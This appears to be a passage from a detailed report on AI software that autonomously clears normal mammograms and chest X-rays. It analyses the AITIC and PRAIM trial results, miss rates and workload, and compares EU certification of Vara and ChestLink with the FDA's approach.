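Researchers can count a cancer only if somebody eventually diagnosed it and the diagnosis reached their records. The Malmö study counted a mammogram as normal if double reading had not led to a cancer diagnosis. The women also had tomosynthesis, which revealed additional cancers that the study did not count. *Large Mammography Study Affirms Value of AI in Breast Cancer Detection* (Hall, 2025) describes a retrospective study of more than 42,000 women in which AI picked out interval and future cancers that radiologists had missed. Some supposedly normal mammograms therefore do show cancer.

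If AI clears one of these mammograms, that is a gross miss but not a net miss, because the radiologists didn't detect the cancer either. A false omission rate that counts only screen-detected cancers leaves these misses out, so it will be too low.

Results can change greatly depending on which cancers are counted. Dembrower and colleagues found that AI missed no screen-detected cancers when it cleared 60% of exams, but Pedemonte and colleagues list the sensitivity of that same simulation as 80.1%. The 80.1% figure presumably includes cancers diagnosed after the screen, many of which may not have been visible at the time.

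Incomplete records also affect which women researchers can include. Pedemonte and colleagues counted a mammogram as negative only if a biopsy had ruled out cancer, or if the woman had never had a biopsy and had a follow-up exam at least two years later. Leibig and colleagues excluded women without a normal follow-up within four and a half years, which could remove those who left the programme or had their last screen at 69. These rules make the labels more reliable, but they may also remove some of the harder normal exams and make the share of mammograms AI could clear look too high.

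Most of these researchers added extra cancers to their samples, which makes the estimate of sensitivity more precise but distorts any rate that depends on how common cancer is. At ONsite, 24% of the test exams showed cancer, compared with less than 1% in ordinary screening. Researchers can correct the proportions by giving normal exams more weight, but this doesn't help if the cancers in the sample are not typical. Some of the cancers in the sample used by Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues were found because someone felt a lump or used ultrasound. These may be harder to see on a mammogram than screen-detected cancers. If so, the study overstated how many cancers AI would miss.

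All the simulations assume that radiologists would read the remaining exams exactly as before, although a larger share would contain cancer. Pedemonte and colleagues doubt that radiologists would notice the difference, since clearing half the exams would raise that share only from about 0.5% to 1.0%.

The assumption becomes less believable as the AI clears more exams. In the Norwegian simulation in which AI cleared 90% of exams, about 5% of the remaining exams would contain a screen-detected cancer, compared with 0.6% in ordinary screening, and radiologists would surely notice the change.

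Seeing the AI's scores could also change radiologists' decisions. Among the Norwegian exams with scores of 6 to 10, 45 had gone to a consensus meeting and were followed by an interval cancer. If radiologists who saw the high scores had found all 45 cancers, that would have more than offset the 17 cancers missed by clearing exams with scores of 1 to 5. Forty-five is an upper limit, because some of the cancers may not have been visible yet.

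Larsen and colleagues warn that halving the number of readings would not necessarily halve radiologists' work. They did not measure how long radiologists would spend on the remaining exams or in consensus meetings. The cleared exams are probably the quickest to read, so the time saved could be well below 50%.

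## What happened when a screening programme tested it prospectively?

In a trial of 31,301 women in Córdoba, Spain, a strategy in which AI cleared 64% of mammograms found more cancers than ordinary double reading, but also led to more recalls. The extra cancers came from the AI support that radiologists had when they read the remaining exams. Clearing exams would by itself have missed 11 of the 198 cancers that double reading found.

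Esperanza Elías-Cabot and her colleagues published the trial, AITIC, in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. Radiologists in Córdoba read the exams left over, so the researchers didn't have to assume how radiologists would read them, as they did in the simulations of old mammograms.

### Two readings of the same mammogram

Women aged 50 to 71 could join if they came for their two-yearly screen between March 2022 and January 2024 and had no breast implants or symptoms. According to the registry entry in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*, participants had been randomly assigned to standard mammography or tomosynthesis. In total, 17,333 had standard mammography and 13,968 had tomosynthesis.

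Each exam then went through two strategies in parallel, as OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes:

- In the standard strategy, two radiologists read the exam without AI.
- In the AI strategy, Transpara (version 1.7) first gave the exam a score from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 7 counted as normal with no human read. Two radiologists read every exam with a score of 8 to 10, with AI support.

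According to BiotechHunter's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs*, the two standard readers worked independently and held no consensus meeting. Presumably, then, suspicion from either reader was enough for a recall.

Every woman in AITIC also had the standard double reading, so if the software cleared a mammogram on which a radiologist saw cancer, she still got further tests. This protected the participants and let the researchers count net misses directly. But it means that the trial tested what rule-out would have done without putting it into practice.

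ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) includes a disclaimer that neither Transpara's European certificate nor its US clearance covers autonomous reading. Vara has a certificate for this use, but it is a different product, so its accuracy can't be inferred from this trial.

### More cancers and more recalls

| | Standard double reading | AI strategy |
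|---|---|---|
| Exams that radiologists read | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Total readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 (6.3 per 1,000) | 228 (7.3 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 13.19% | 13.23% |

The software cleared 19,917 exams, and the number of readings fell by 63.6%. An early version of the registry entry, CenterWatch's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs in Córdoba (AITIC)*, had predicted that reading would fall by more than half, with detection and recall both non-inferior to standard reading.

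The prediction about recall failed. AITIC was a noninferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than an agreed margin. The margin was a relative difference of 5%, so recall could rise from 4.8% to about 5.0%. It rose to 5.5%, a relative increase of 14.8%. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, incorrectly reports that recall achieved noninferiority. The AI strategy was superior for cancer detection.

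The published rates imply that the AI strategy would have recalled about 220 more women and found 30 more cancers. That is one more cancer for about every seven extra recalls, which is close to the usual yield of a recall in Córdoba.

It is less clear how much the extra cancers matter. The AI strategy found 10.1% more invasive cancers and 35% more carcinomas in situ, which are still confined to the ducts or lobules where they began. Together with the totals, those percentages imply that invasive cancers rose from 158 to 174 and carcinomas in situ from 40 to 54. Nearly half of the net gain was in situ disease, some of which would never have harmed the woman. The additional invasive cancers tended to be small and low-grade. Finding these early could spare women harsher treatment or lead to treatment of tumours that would have stayed harmless, and it is impossible to tell which from the number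 of cancers detected.

The researchers measured workload only as the number of readings, but recalls also take radiologists' time. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, cite an average of 59 seconds per reading. At that speed, the 39,834 avoided readings would save about 650 hours. The additional recalls would cancel out this saving only if each took a radiologist almost three hours. The real saving is probably smaller than 650 hours, because the cleared exams are quicker to read.

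### The 24 missed cancers

The two strategies together found 252 cancers. Both found 174 of them, the AI strategy alone found 54, and standard reading alone found 24.

Of the 24 cancers that the AI strategy missed, 11 were in exams the AI had cleared. The other 13 were in exams that two radiologists had read with AI support without detecting the cancer. Radiologists differ in what they detect, so if two pairs read the same exams without AI, the second pair would also miss some cancers that the first found.

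Eleven cancers in 19,917 cleared exams is a false omission rate of 0.55 per 1,000 (95% confidence interval about 0.3 to 1.0). If the programme had cleared the same number of exams at random, they would have included about 160 of the 252 cancers.

The AI strategy missed 11 of the 252 known cancers, or 4.4%. That figure slightly understates the loss, because the 252 include 54 cancers that only the AI strategy found. Those had to be in exams with high scores, since nobody in that strategy read the others. The strategy missed 5.6% of the 198 cancers that standard reading found, which is a fairer measure. In the Norwegian simulation by Larsen and colleagues, clearing exams with the same scores would have missed 4.4% of the cancers that double reading had found. The two results are compatible, because 11 misses in Córdoba are too few to distinguish 5.6% from 4.4%.

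ScreenPoint Medical compares the 11 cancers missed with Transpara to the 54 missed without it. The first figure leaves out 13 cancers that radiologists missed despite AI support. With those included, the AI strategy still missed fewer cancers, 24 against 54, but the difference is a factor of about two rather than five.

The company also reports that, for 91% of the missed cancers, only one of the two standard readers had spotted the cancer. That percentage is consistent with 10 of the 11 cancers in cleared exams, and suggests that most of them were hard to see. They still count as net misses, but a programme that requires both readers to agree, or that settles disagreements in a meeting, might have dismissed some of these suspicions, which would make its net loss smaller.

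### Clearing exams and supporting readers

AITIC changed two things at once. The software removed the low-scoring exams, and it also helped radiologists with the rest. Sorting the cancers by score separates the two effects fairly well:

| Cancers found in exams scored | Standard double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 (19,917 exams) | 11 | 0 |
| 8 to 10 (11,384 exams) | 187 | 228 |
| All | 198 | 228 |

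The programme found 11 fewer cancers because the AI cleared some exams with no human read. Among the remaining exams, radiologists with AI support found 41 more cancers than the standard readers did, which gives the headline net gain of 30.

A programme could therefore choose either one without the other. The table below gives estimates of what would have happened in Córdoba under five arrangements, of which only the first and last were tested.

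| Scores 1 to 7 | Scores 8 to 10 | Readings | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers | Two readers | 62,602 | 198 |
| Cleared | Two readers | 22,768 | 187 |
| Two readers | Two readers with AI support | 62,602 | 239 |
| One reader | Two readers with AI support | 42,685 | About 234 |
| Cleared | Two readers with AI support | 22,768 | 228 |

Rule-out with no other change (second row) would have found 5.6% fewer cancers than standard reading, which is outside the trial's 5% margin. AITIC therefore supports clearing exams only if two radiologists, with AI support, read all the remaining exams. Vara's certificate requires only one reader for the rest.

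The fourth row assumes that a single reader would have caught the one cancer that both readers saw and half of the ten that only one of them saw. Keeping that reader would have required 19,917 readings and recovered about six cancers, or one per 3,300 readings. The trial's results can't determine whether that is a good use of resources.

The whole rise in recall also came from the exams that radiologists read with AI support, because clearing an exam without a human read can only prevent a recall. These radiologists recalled about 15% of the women whose exams they read.

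Earlier research is consistent with this. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviews 13 studies, two of which test the two effects separately. In an earlier Córdoba study, also by Elías-Cabot and colleagues, radiologists double read every exam with Transpara's support, and the AI cleared none. They detected 9.00 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.83 without AI. Recall was 6.10%, compared with 5.40%, a relative rise of 13% that is close to the 14.8% in AITIC. The two groups were screened at different times, though, so AI may not explain all of the difference in detection.

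The other study, by Dahlblom and colleagues, simulated clearing alone on tomosynthesis exams from Malmö. When Transpara cleared about half of the exams and two radiologists read the rest, detection fell from 8.60 to 8.19 per 1,000 and recall fell from 3.60% to 2.81%. The roughly 5% drop in detection was similar to the loss from clearing in Córdoba.

The effect of "AI support" in AITIC may have had several sources. The software helped the radiologists with each image, and they knew it had not cleared the exams they were reading. Cancer was also more common in those exams: the radiologists found it in 2% of them, about three times the usual share. The trial cannot show how much each factor contributed.

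### A worse result in tomosynthesis

The Radiology Business article *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* describes the results as consistent across both types of imaging, but the other reports contradict this.

| | Standard mammography | Tomosynthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance share | 62.1% | 65.5% |
| Change in cancers found | Up 1.6 per 1,000 | No significant change |
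| Change in recall | Up 1.3 percentage points | No significant change |
| Standard-reading cancers in cleared exams | 2 | 9 |
| The same per 1,000 cleared exams | 0.2 | 1.0 |

An increase of 1.6 per 1,000 among 17,333 women is about 28 cancers, so nearly all of the net gain of 30 came from standard mammography. Nearly all of the extra recalls also came from standard mammography.

Nine of the 11 cancers in cleared exams were in tomosynthesis exams. The numbers are small, but if the risk were the same for both types of exam, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. Because women were randomly assigned, differences between the two groups are also unlikely to explain it.

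There are two plausible explanations. Transpara 1.7 may have been weaker on tomosynthesis, or radiologists may see subtle cancers in the thin slices that they would have missed on standard images, which leaves more cancers for the software to miss. Either way, anyone planning rule-out in a tomosynthesis programme should expect a larger loss in cancer detection than the overall 0.55 per 1,000. According to Allegretto, Elías-Cabot and colleagues call for more research on AI in tomosynthesis.

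### Why interval cancers cannot decide it

Interval cancers are the usual check on a screening programme, but in AITIC they cannot show which strategy was better.

The trial's paired design rules out comparing interval cancer rates between the two strategies, as OncoDaily also notes. If the software cleared a woman's mammogram but a standard reader noticed her cancer, she had further tests and treatment. Under the AI strategy alone, that cancer might have surfaced a year later as an interval cancer. The same is true, under standard reading alone, of the 54 women whose cancers only the AI strategy found. Any interval cancer that does appear in the trial must be in a woman whom neither strategy recalled, so it counts equally against both.

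Following the women would still help estimate gross misses. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, from Norway, gives an idea of how many the trial's count leaves out. The 70% of exams with the lowest AI scores contained 107 of 5,977 screen-detected cancers (1.8%) but 625 of 1,812 interval cancers (34.5%). Counting only screen-detected cancers would have included about one in seven of the cancers in those exams.

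If interval cancers were as common in Córdoba and the same proportion had low scores, the cleared exams would contain roughly 20 of them in addition to the 11 known cancers. This is only a rough guide because the software and the women differ. None of the 20 would be an additional miss, since human readers would have missed them too.

Comparing interval cancers requires two separate groups of women, which the Swedish trial MASAI had. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial was designed to show only that AI was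 no worse, and it did. But a radiologist read every low-risk mammogram in MASAI, so its result is good evidence for AI support and for dropping a second reader, but not for dropping both readers.

### Other prospective trials

The closest thing to a second prospective test is ScreenTrustCAD, which covered 55,581 women in Sweden. Two radiologists and a program from Lunit read every mammogram, and one of the planned comparisons treated the software as the only reader. Sossavi and colleagues report 4.43 cancers per 1,000 and a recall rate of 1.55% for AI alone, compared with 4.50 per 1,000 and 2.93% for double reading. Cancer detection by AI alone met the trial's criterion for noninferiority. But the software's threshold was not chosen for clearing exams, and Sossavi and colleagues leave the AI-only result out of their pooled analysis because it has no direct equivalent in practice.

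The other large trials keep a human reader even in the AI strategy:

| Trial | Size | Readers of a low-risk exam in the AI strategy | Readers it has in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| AITIC, Spain | 31,301 women | None | Two |
| ScreenTrustCAD, Sweden | 55,581 women | None (AI-only comparison) | Two |
| GEMINI, Scotland | 10,889 women | One | Two |
| MASAI, Sweden | Over 100,000 women | One | One |
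| EDITH, UK | 660,000 women planned | One | One |
| PRISM, US | 400,000 exams planned | One | One |

In GEMINI, de Vries and colleagues simulated several ways of letting AI replace the second reader when it agreed with the first. One would have cut reading by 37% without missing any cancer that routine screening had found. An IT fault kept 4,992 mammograms from reaching the software, and another 1,260 went unscored because they fell outside its intended use. A service that relied on rule-out would need enough radiologists to read such exams.

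In PRISM, a radiologist fully interprets every mammogram, according to UCLA Health. ScreenPoint Medical's *Transpara in RCTs* lists a Norwegian trial of 140,000 women that also combines the software with radiologists. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the German study PRAIM, which had human readers as well. In Denmark's Capital Region, Transpara became the first reader for likely normal mammograms in 2021. Imaging Technology News (2022) reports that these made up 58% of exams and that using Transpara for them cut reading by 29%. Since 29 is half of 58, one radiologist must still have read these exams.

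At least one person therefore read every mammogram in these trials. A direct test would randomly assign some women to a group whose low-risk exams go unread by humans, then compare interval cancer rates between groups. In AITIC, clearing low-risk exams by AI alone would have missed 11 cancers among 31,301 women, or 0.35 per 1,000 screened. If all of them surfaced as interval cancers, an interval cancer rate like that in MASAI's standard group would rise from 1.76 to about 2.1 per 1,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, a trial would need roughly 250,000 women in each group.

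EDITH comes close to that scale, with 220,000 women planned for each of its three groups and at least three years of follow-up for interval cancers. But at least one human expert looks at every image, according to the protocol in ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025).

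## What evidence did European certification rest on?

Most of the evidence behind both certificates is private. Oxipit announced two results from a pilot on more than 500,000 chest X-rays. Vara points to years of monitoring and to PRAIM, a published study of 461,818 women in which radiologists could read every mammogram. The US FDA does not appear to have authorised any such product for chest X-rays or mammograms.

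### How a Class IIb device gets its certificate

The manufacturer first defines the intended use, which is what the device does and for whom, and this determines the risk class. Hardian Health, a consultancy that helps companies bring health technology to market, quotes the relevant rule of the EU's Medical Device Regulation in its critique of ChestLink. Under that rule, software that informs diagnosis or treatment normally belongs in Class IIa. It belongs in Class IIb if the resulting decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or an operation, and in Class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm.

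A missed lung or breast cancer can be fatal, so one could argue for Class III. The consultancy Hardian Health had not seen Oxipit's file. It assumes the company argued that a missed abnormality could cause serious harm but not death, and it finds that argument reasonable. An X-ray that would otherwise wait three months for a radiologist is not being treated as critical, and emergency patients with a suspected critical problem should have a CT scan anyway. The argument is weaker for breast screening, where a woman whose mammogram is cleared has no other test and may wait two years for her next mammogram. Vara did not explain in its announcement how it justified Class IIb.

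The manufacturer then writes a clinical evaluation, which sets out the evidence that the device is safe and performs as claimed. A notified body checks this evaluation, the rest of the technical file and the manufacturer's quality system. If satisfied, it issues a certificate that allows the manufacturer to sell the device across the EU. Hardian Health says Oxipit must also update its clinical evaluation every year with data from real use.

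Oxipit's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, which Hardian Health calls "notoriously strict." Vara has not named its notified body, according to The Next Web.

The public can see only some of the documents:

| Document | What it contains | Can the public see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | What the device does | Yes, for ChestLink |
| Entry in EUDAMED, the EU's device database | Registration details | Yes |
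| Certificate and declaration of conformity | The approval, and the manufacturer's statement that the device meets the law | If the company shares them |
| Instructions for use | Conditions, limits and warnings | Not for ChestLink in 2022 |
| Clinical evaluation | Test results and their analysis | No |
| Notified body's assessment | The assessors' questions and conclusions | No |

EU law requires manufacturers to publish a summary of safety and clinical performance for implants and Class III devices, but not for Class IIb software.

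Even the public documents can leave it unclear whether a device is certified to work autonomously. According to Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?*, the ChestLink certificate describes a "standalone computer assisted diagnostic medical device for chest X-ray analysis and reporting." That wording would also fit software that drafts reports for a radiologist to check. The device's class doesn't settle the question either. In 2022, at least three other chest X-ray products were in Class IIb, though their makers did not claim that they worked autonomously. Vara's tomosynthesis software received the same class in June 2026 (Vara, 2026).

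### ChestLink's pilot

ChestLink's intended use limits normal reports to X-rays that the software classifies with confidence as having no "actionable radiological findings." The published text does not define "actionable" or specify which patients the software is for. Hardian Health would consider Class IIb clearly adequate for a product limited to outpatients.

The evidence Oxipit announced in March 2022 came from a pilot at several sites, where ChestLink had processed more than 500,000 X-rays over more than a year. Chief executive Gediminas Peksys said that a sensitivity of 99% had "translated to zero clinically relevant errors at our deployment institutions." AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI* repeated both results and attributed them to the company.

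During the pilot, ChestLink produced preliminary reports, which Oxipit's medical staff and the hospitals' radiologists checked. The people who decided whether an error was clinically relevant therefore probably included the manufacturer's employees. The hospital radiologists were more independent, but they knew what ChestLink had concluded.

A sensitivity of 99% also would not normally produce zero relevant errors. If half of the 500,000 X-rays were abnormal, roughly as in Oulu and Birmingham, ChestLink would have cleared 1% of the abnormal ones, or about 2,500. To find no relevant errors, the reviewers would have had to judge every one of those unimportant.

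Later tests make this hard to believe. In Birmingham, researchers ran ChestLink on 82,761 X-rays and found 15 clinically significant disagreements, which would be about 90 in 500,000 X-rays. At the rate of remaining misses in Oulu, there would be about 470, although most of the Oulu misses were slight changes that the pilot's reviewers might have dismissed.

The reviewers may have used a narrow definition of "clinically relevant" or checked only some of the cleared X-rays, or the claim may cover only some of the pilot sites. The total of 500,000 does not help to decide between these explanations, because it includes every X-ray that ChestLink processed. Only the cleared X-rays could have been wrongly reported as normal, and Oxipit's announcement does not give their number.

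Hardian Health wrote its critique soon after the announcement, when nobody had published a peer-reviewed study of ChestLink. The consultancy asked how Oxipit had established that an X-ray was normal. It wanted this done preferably by several radiologists who did not know the software's result, perhaps with follow-up CT scans. It also asked for the size of the training set, the mix of patients and the confidence intervals. It did not accuse Oxipit of breaking any rule, since the law does not require companies to publish these details.

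In its critique, Hardian Health misreads the main figure, 99% sensitivity, as meaning that about 99 of every 100 normal reports were correct. This confuses sensitivity with the negative predictive value. In the later Danish study, sensitivity was also about 99%, but 7.7% of the normal reports were wrong.

Oxipit's 2023 article *How a small team in Vilnius beat Silicon Valley* says that the company trained ChestLink on more than 500,000 images, a figure easily confused with the size of the pilot. The article cites the Danish and Finnish studies as evidence of accuracy, rather than a publication of the pilot. Neither study was public when ChestLink received its certificate, so they support the product but cannot show what convinced the notified body.

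### What Vara has disclosed

Vara's certificate covers exams that the software classes as clearly normal, in organised screening only. Vara names three things behind it:

- the PRAIM study, which the company calls "an important evidence base"
- seven years of monitoring its software in clinical use
- ATMON, a safety system that returns a site to full human reading if performance moves outside set limits

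Vara gives most of the credit to the safety system. Its chief executive, Jonas Muff, writes in the company's post on the certificate that the obstacle "had little to do with the performance of the algorithms." In his view, good accuracy in a study was not enough, because software can perform differently with new scanners, at new sites or in a changing population.

Vara also presents ATMON as the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires. The Next Web points out that this requirement will not apply to medical devices until August 2028. The 2026 certificate is an approval under the Medical Device Regulation, so it does not show that the software complies with the AI Act.

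Vara's announcement doesn't give the certified mode's sensitivity, its miss rate or the share of exams it clears as normal. PRAIM is therefore the best public evidence on how Vara's software might perform if nobody read the exams it called normal.

### How PRAIM worked

PRAIM ran at 12 sites in Germany's screening programme between July 2021 and February 2023. The published study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, covers 463,094 women aged 50 to 69. Excluding cancelled exams and missing outcomes left 461,818 women for analysis, a figure that The Next Web says is not in the paper. MedTech Dive notes that Vara funded the study. Vara's chief technology officer, Stefan Bunk, is a co-author.

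Each woman had four standard mammography images, which two of the 119 participating radiologists read independently. If either saw something suspicious, a consensus conference decided whether to recall her. For each exam, each radiologist could choose between Vara's viewing software and the usual viewer. The exam was assigned to the AI group if at least one of them used Vara, which put 260,739 women in the AI group and 201,079 in the control group. For more than half of the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used Vara.

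Vara's software had two functions, each based on its own AI models. The first labelled exams "normal" in the worklist if they looked highly unsuspicious. The developers had used older German exams to set its threshold so that about 60% would get the label. In PRAIM, 56.7% of exams got it.

The second function, the safety net, applied to exams the software rated highly suspicious. The radiologist first read the exam without help. If the radiologist called it unsuspicious, the software showed a warning with the suspicious area marked, which the radiologist could accept or reject. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these warnings and accepted 1,077, leading to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. According to the study, these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the other radiologist might have noticed some of them.

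### More cancers, in groups that radiologists chose

Screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, a relative increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall was 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. The study aimed to show that detection was at most 10% lower with AI, and it easily met that target.

These rates are adjusted because the two groups were not comparable. Radiologists could see the "normal" label before they chose a viewer. Some read the exams with that label in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual one for the rest, partly because Vara's viewer lacked a useful zoom function and partly because annotations from different viewers did not display well together at consensus conferences. The AI group therefore contained too many easy exams. The unadjusted detection rates were closer, at 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000.

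The researchers had not expected this, so they had to change their analysis plan. They estimated how likely each exam was to end up in the AI group, based on its pair of radiologists and the software's label, and gave the most weight to exams that could easily have ended up in either group. They chose this method after testing several on simulated data. A placebo analysis, in which AI should have made no difference, showed a difference of 0.8%, although the interval ran from about −10% to +12%. Also adjusting for breast density and age did not change the result.

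The adjustment seems careful, but randomly assigning the women would have been more convincing. MASAI and AITIC also found more cancers with AI support, so the increase in PRAIM is less likely to be only a product of the adjustment.

The value of finding the extra cancers is less certain because, as in AITIC, many were carcinomas in situ. Detection of these rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while detection of invasive cancers rose only from 4.8 to 5.2, which could be due to chance.

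### Cancers in the exams labelled normal

For autonomous rule-out, the cancers that radiologists found in exams labelled "normal" matter more than the headline result. The software labelled every exam in both groups and radiologists read them all, so these cancers are the net misses that rule-out would have caused.

| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| All exams | 260,739 | 201,079 |
| Exams labelled normal | 154,891 (59.4%) | 107,164 (53.3%) |
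| Recalls from these exams | 1,905 | 1,162 |
| Cancers found in these exams | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers per 1,000 of these exams | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Share of all the cancers found in the group | 1.2% | 2.1% |

Radiologists found 45 cancers in the 262,055 exams the AI labelled normal, or about one in 5,800. Clearing the same number of exams at random would have missed about 1,630 of the 2,881 cancers found in the study. Clearing the exams the AI labelled normal would have avoided just over 3,000 recalls of women without cancer.

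The rate of 0.17 per 1,000 is close to the rate for standard mammography in AITIC. The two studies used different software, so their similar rates are encouraging for rule-out in general.

The cancer rate in the AI group was about half that in the control group. Chance could explain this, since the numbers are small. Alternatively, radiologists who saw the "normal" label may have looked less carefully and missed cancers they would otherwise have found. If so, the 20 cancers in the AI group understate the number of net misses. The recall figures do not support this explanation, because radiologists in the AI group recalled slightly more of the women whose exams had the label.

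The control group probably gives the better estimate of how many cancers rule-out would miss in a programme that now uses ordinary double reading. If that programme cleared the labelled exams and changed nothing else, it would miss about 2% of the cancers it now detects, or about 12 per 100,000 women screened.

The researchers also calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the labelled exams in the AI group. They call this scenario "fictitious." Every exam with the label counted as normal, and all other exams kept their actual result. The adjusted results were:

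| Compared with the control group | Radiologists read all exams | No human read of exams labelled normal |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | Up 17.6% | Up 16.7% |
| Recalls | Down 2.5% | Down 15.0% |
| Number of readings | No reduction | Down 56.7% |

Detection stays well above the control group's because the scenario keeps the safety net. As in AITIC, the gain comes from using AI to support radiologists, not from leaving exams unread.

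The 56.7% also overstates the time saved. Radiologists in the AI group spent a mean of 39 seconds on an exam labelled normal and 67 seconds on any other. At those speeds, removing the labelled exams would save about 46% of their reading time.

### From PRAIM to the certified mode

PRAIM provides good evidence that Vara rarely gave its "normal" label to a standard mammogram on which two German radiologists could detect a cancer. The evidence comes from many women, 12 sites and scanners from five manufacturers. Using it to support a programme in which no radiologist reads the exams Vara labels normal requires several further assumptions.

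One assumption is that the certified software labels exams as accurately as the versions in PRAIM. Vara updated its AI models three times during the study and has since released one that compares up to three earlier screening rounds. Newer models may well be better, but the threshold for labeling an exam "clearly normal" matters as much as the model. Vara did not say in its announcement whether the software still labels about 57% of exams "clearly normal" or a smaller and safer share.

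PRAIM also differs from the certificate on exams that the software does not clear: two radiologists read all of them in PRAIM, while the certificate requires only one. The announcement does not say that a site must use the safety net. PRAIM provides no evidence on a programme in which software clears some exams and the rest have neither a second reader nor a safety net.

In its announcement, Vara also says it is certified for tomosynthesis, but does not state whether this includes autonomous triage. PRAIM tested only standard mammography. If the new certificate includes tomosynthesis, the results from AITIC are a reason for caution.

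The most important missing result is the number of interval cancers. The published study followed women for at least 200 days, long enough to record cancers found through screening but not those that appeared later. An analysis of interval cancers was planned after two to three years. The last participants reached three years by February 2026, but Vara's September 2026 announcement gives no results. Follow-up could also show whether the "normal" label made radiologists less careful. If it did, exams with that label should have more interval cancers in the AI group than in the control group.

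The notified body may have seen stronger evidence than PRAIM. Vara says it has tracked every case in clinical use since 2019 and its software now processes more than 250,000 screenings a month. If the software labels exams "normal" as often as it did in PRAIM, radiologists read more of these labelled exams in two months than in the whole study. Matching those exams with cancer records could give a much more precise miss rate for the current software. Radiologists would still have read the exams, since the certified mode was new.

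### The position in the United States

The FDA sorts radiology AI into types, and the common ones are intended for images that a doctor will read. ACR (2026), a letter to the FDA from the American College of Radiology, lists four: software that detects abnormalities, software that helps diagnose them, software that does both, and software that moves urgent exams up the queue.

Recent decisions fit these types. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database classes CXRDetectAI, a chest X-ray product, as prioritisation software. *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes another, cleared in September 2026, that marks suspected abnormalities for the reader. Aidoc (2026) announced in June that the FDA had given "breakthrough" status to software that drafts chest X-ray reports. That status speeds up review but does not authorise the software,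 and a clinician would still approve each report.

A new kind of device usually needs the FDA's De Novo route, which IDx-DR took in 2018. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) counts 86 AI devices authorised between April and June 2026, only two of them by this route, one for neurological classification and one for burn wounds. These records suggest that the FDA has not authorised autonomous rule-out for chest X-rays or mammograms, though only its complete list of devices could confirm that. According to IndiaAI, Oxipit said in 2022 that it planned to apply.

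The evidence the FDA usually asks for would not suit rule-out software. ACR says the agency commonly recommends studies in which several readers interpret the same exams, to show that the software improves their performance. But no one reads the exams that rule-out software clears, so there is no reader performance to improve. The IDx-DR trial is a closer precedent because it tested the software working alone. Fan, Thompson and colleagues designed their expected-utility method for rule-out software, but it is a research proposal, not a formal requirement.

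The US process is more open than the European one. Under the FDA's main clearance route, called 510(k), a manufacturer shows that its device is equivalent to one already on the market, and the FDA publishes a summary for devices it clears this way. ACR calls these summaries the public's primary source on a device's performance and limits. In Europe, buyers of ChestLink or Vara have to ask the company for such information.

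### The objections of US radiologists

When ChestLink received its certificate in 2022, journalists recalled an objection that US radiologists had made two years earlier. After the FDA held a workshop on AI in radiology, ACR and RSNA (2020) wrote to the agency to oppose autonomous software, including software that identifies normal exams, according to Ridley in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*.

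The societies argued that scanners and imaging methods vary too much between hospitals, that software often performs poorly on new groups of patients, and that nobody could reliably check its performance over time. They also said that software replacing a doctor should be able to use the patient's context and notice secondary findings. They considered this level of safety "a long way off."

According to *Radiologists to FDA* (Oakes, 2020), radiologists wanted developers to test software on varied data from many sites and state which equipment it works with. They wanted the FDA to wait until supervised AI was in wider use, learn from its performance and continue to check products after approval.

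Oxipit and Vara do not reply to the letter in their certification announcements, but their products address parts of it. ChestLink starts under supervision at each hospital and leaves any doubtful X-ray to a radiologist. Vara tested its software at many sites, and Muff says ATMON was created to deal with the same problem of changing equipment and populations. Neither company has resolved the objection about context, which matters more for ChestLink because its patients have symptoms, while Vara's certificate covers only women without them.

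The profession has since become somewhat more open to autonomous AI. A statement co-written by John Mongan, chair of RSNA's AI committee, suggests ways to assess whether a tool is suitable for autonomous use (Imaging Technology News, 2024). But in its 2026 letter, ACR still wanted radiology AI covered by a proposed exemption from FDA review to be available only to users who can interpret the images without it.

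## Is it in use, and how much work does it save?

Autonomous rule-out has reached few patients in Europe so far. Two Lithuanian clinics use ChestLink to clear chest X-rays of people who need a health certificate, although radiologists at one of them still have to sign every report. Moscow claims to clear preventive X-rays on a far larger scale. Vara has not named a screening programme that uses its new mode. The share of radiologists' time that AI saves is smaller than the share of exams it clears, because normal exams are the quickest to read.

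### ChestLink in Lithuania and the Netherlands

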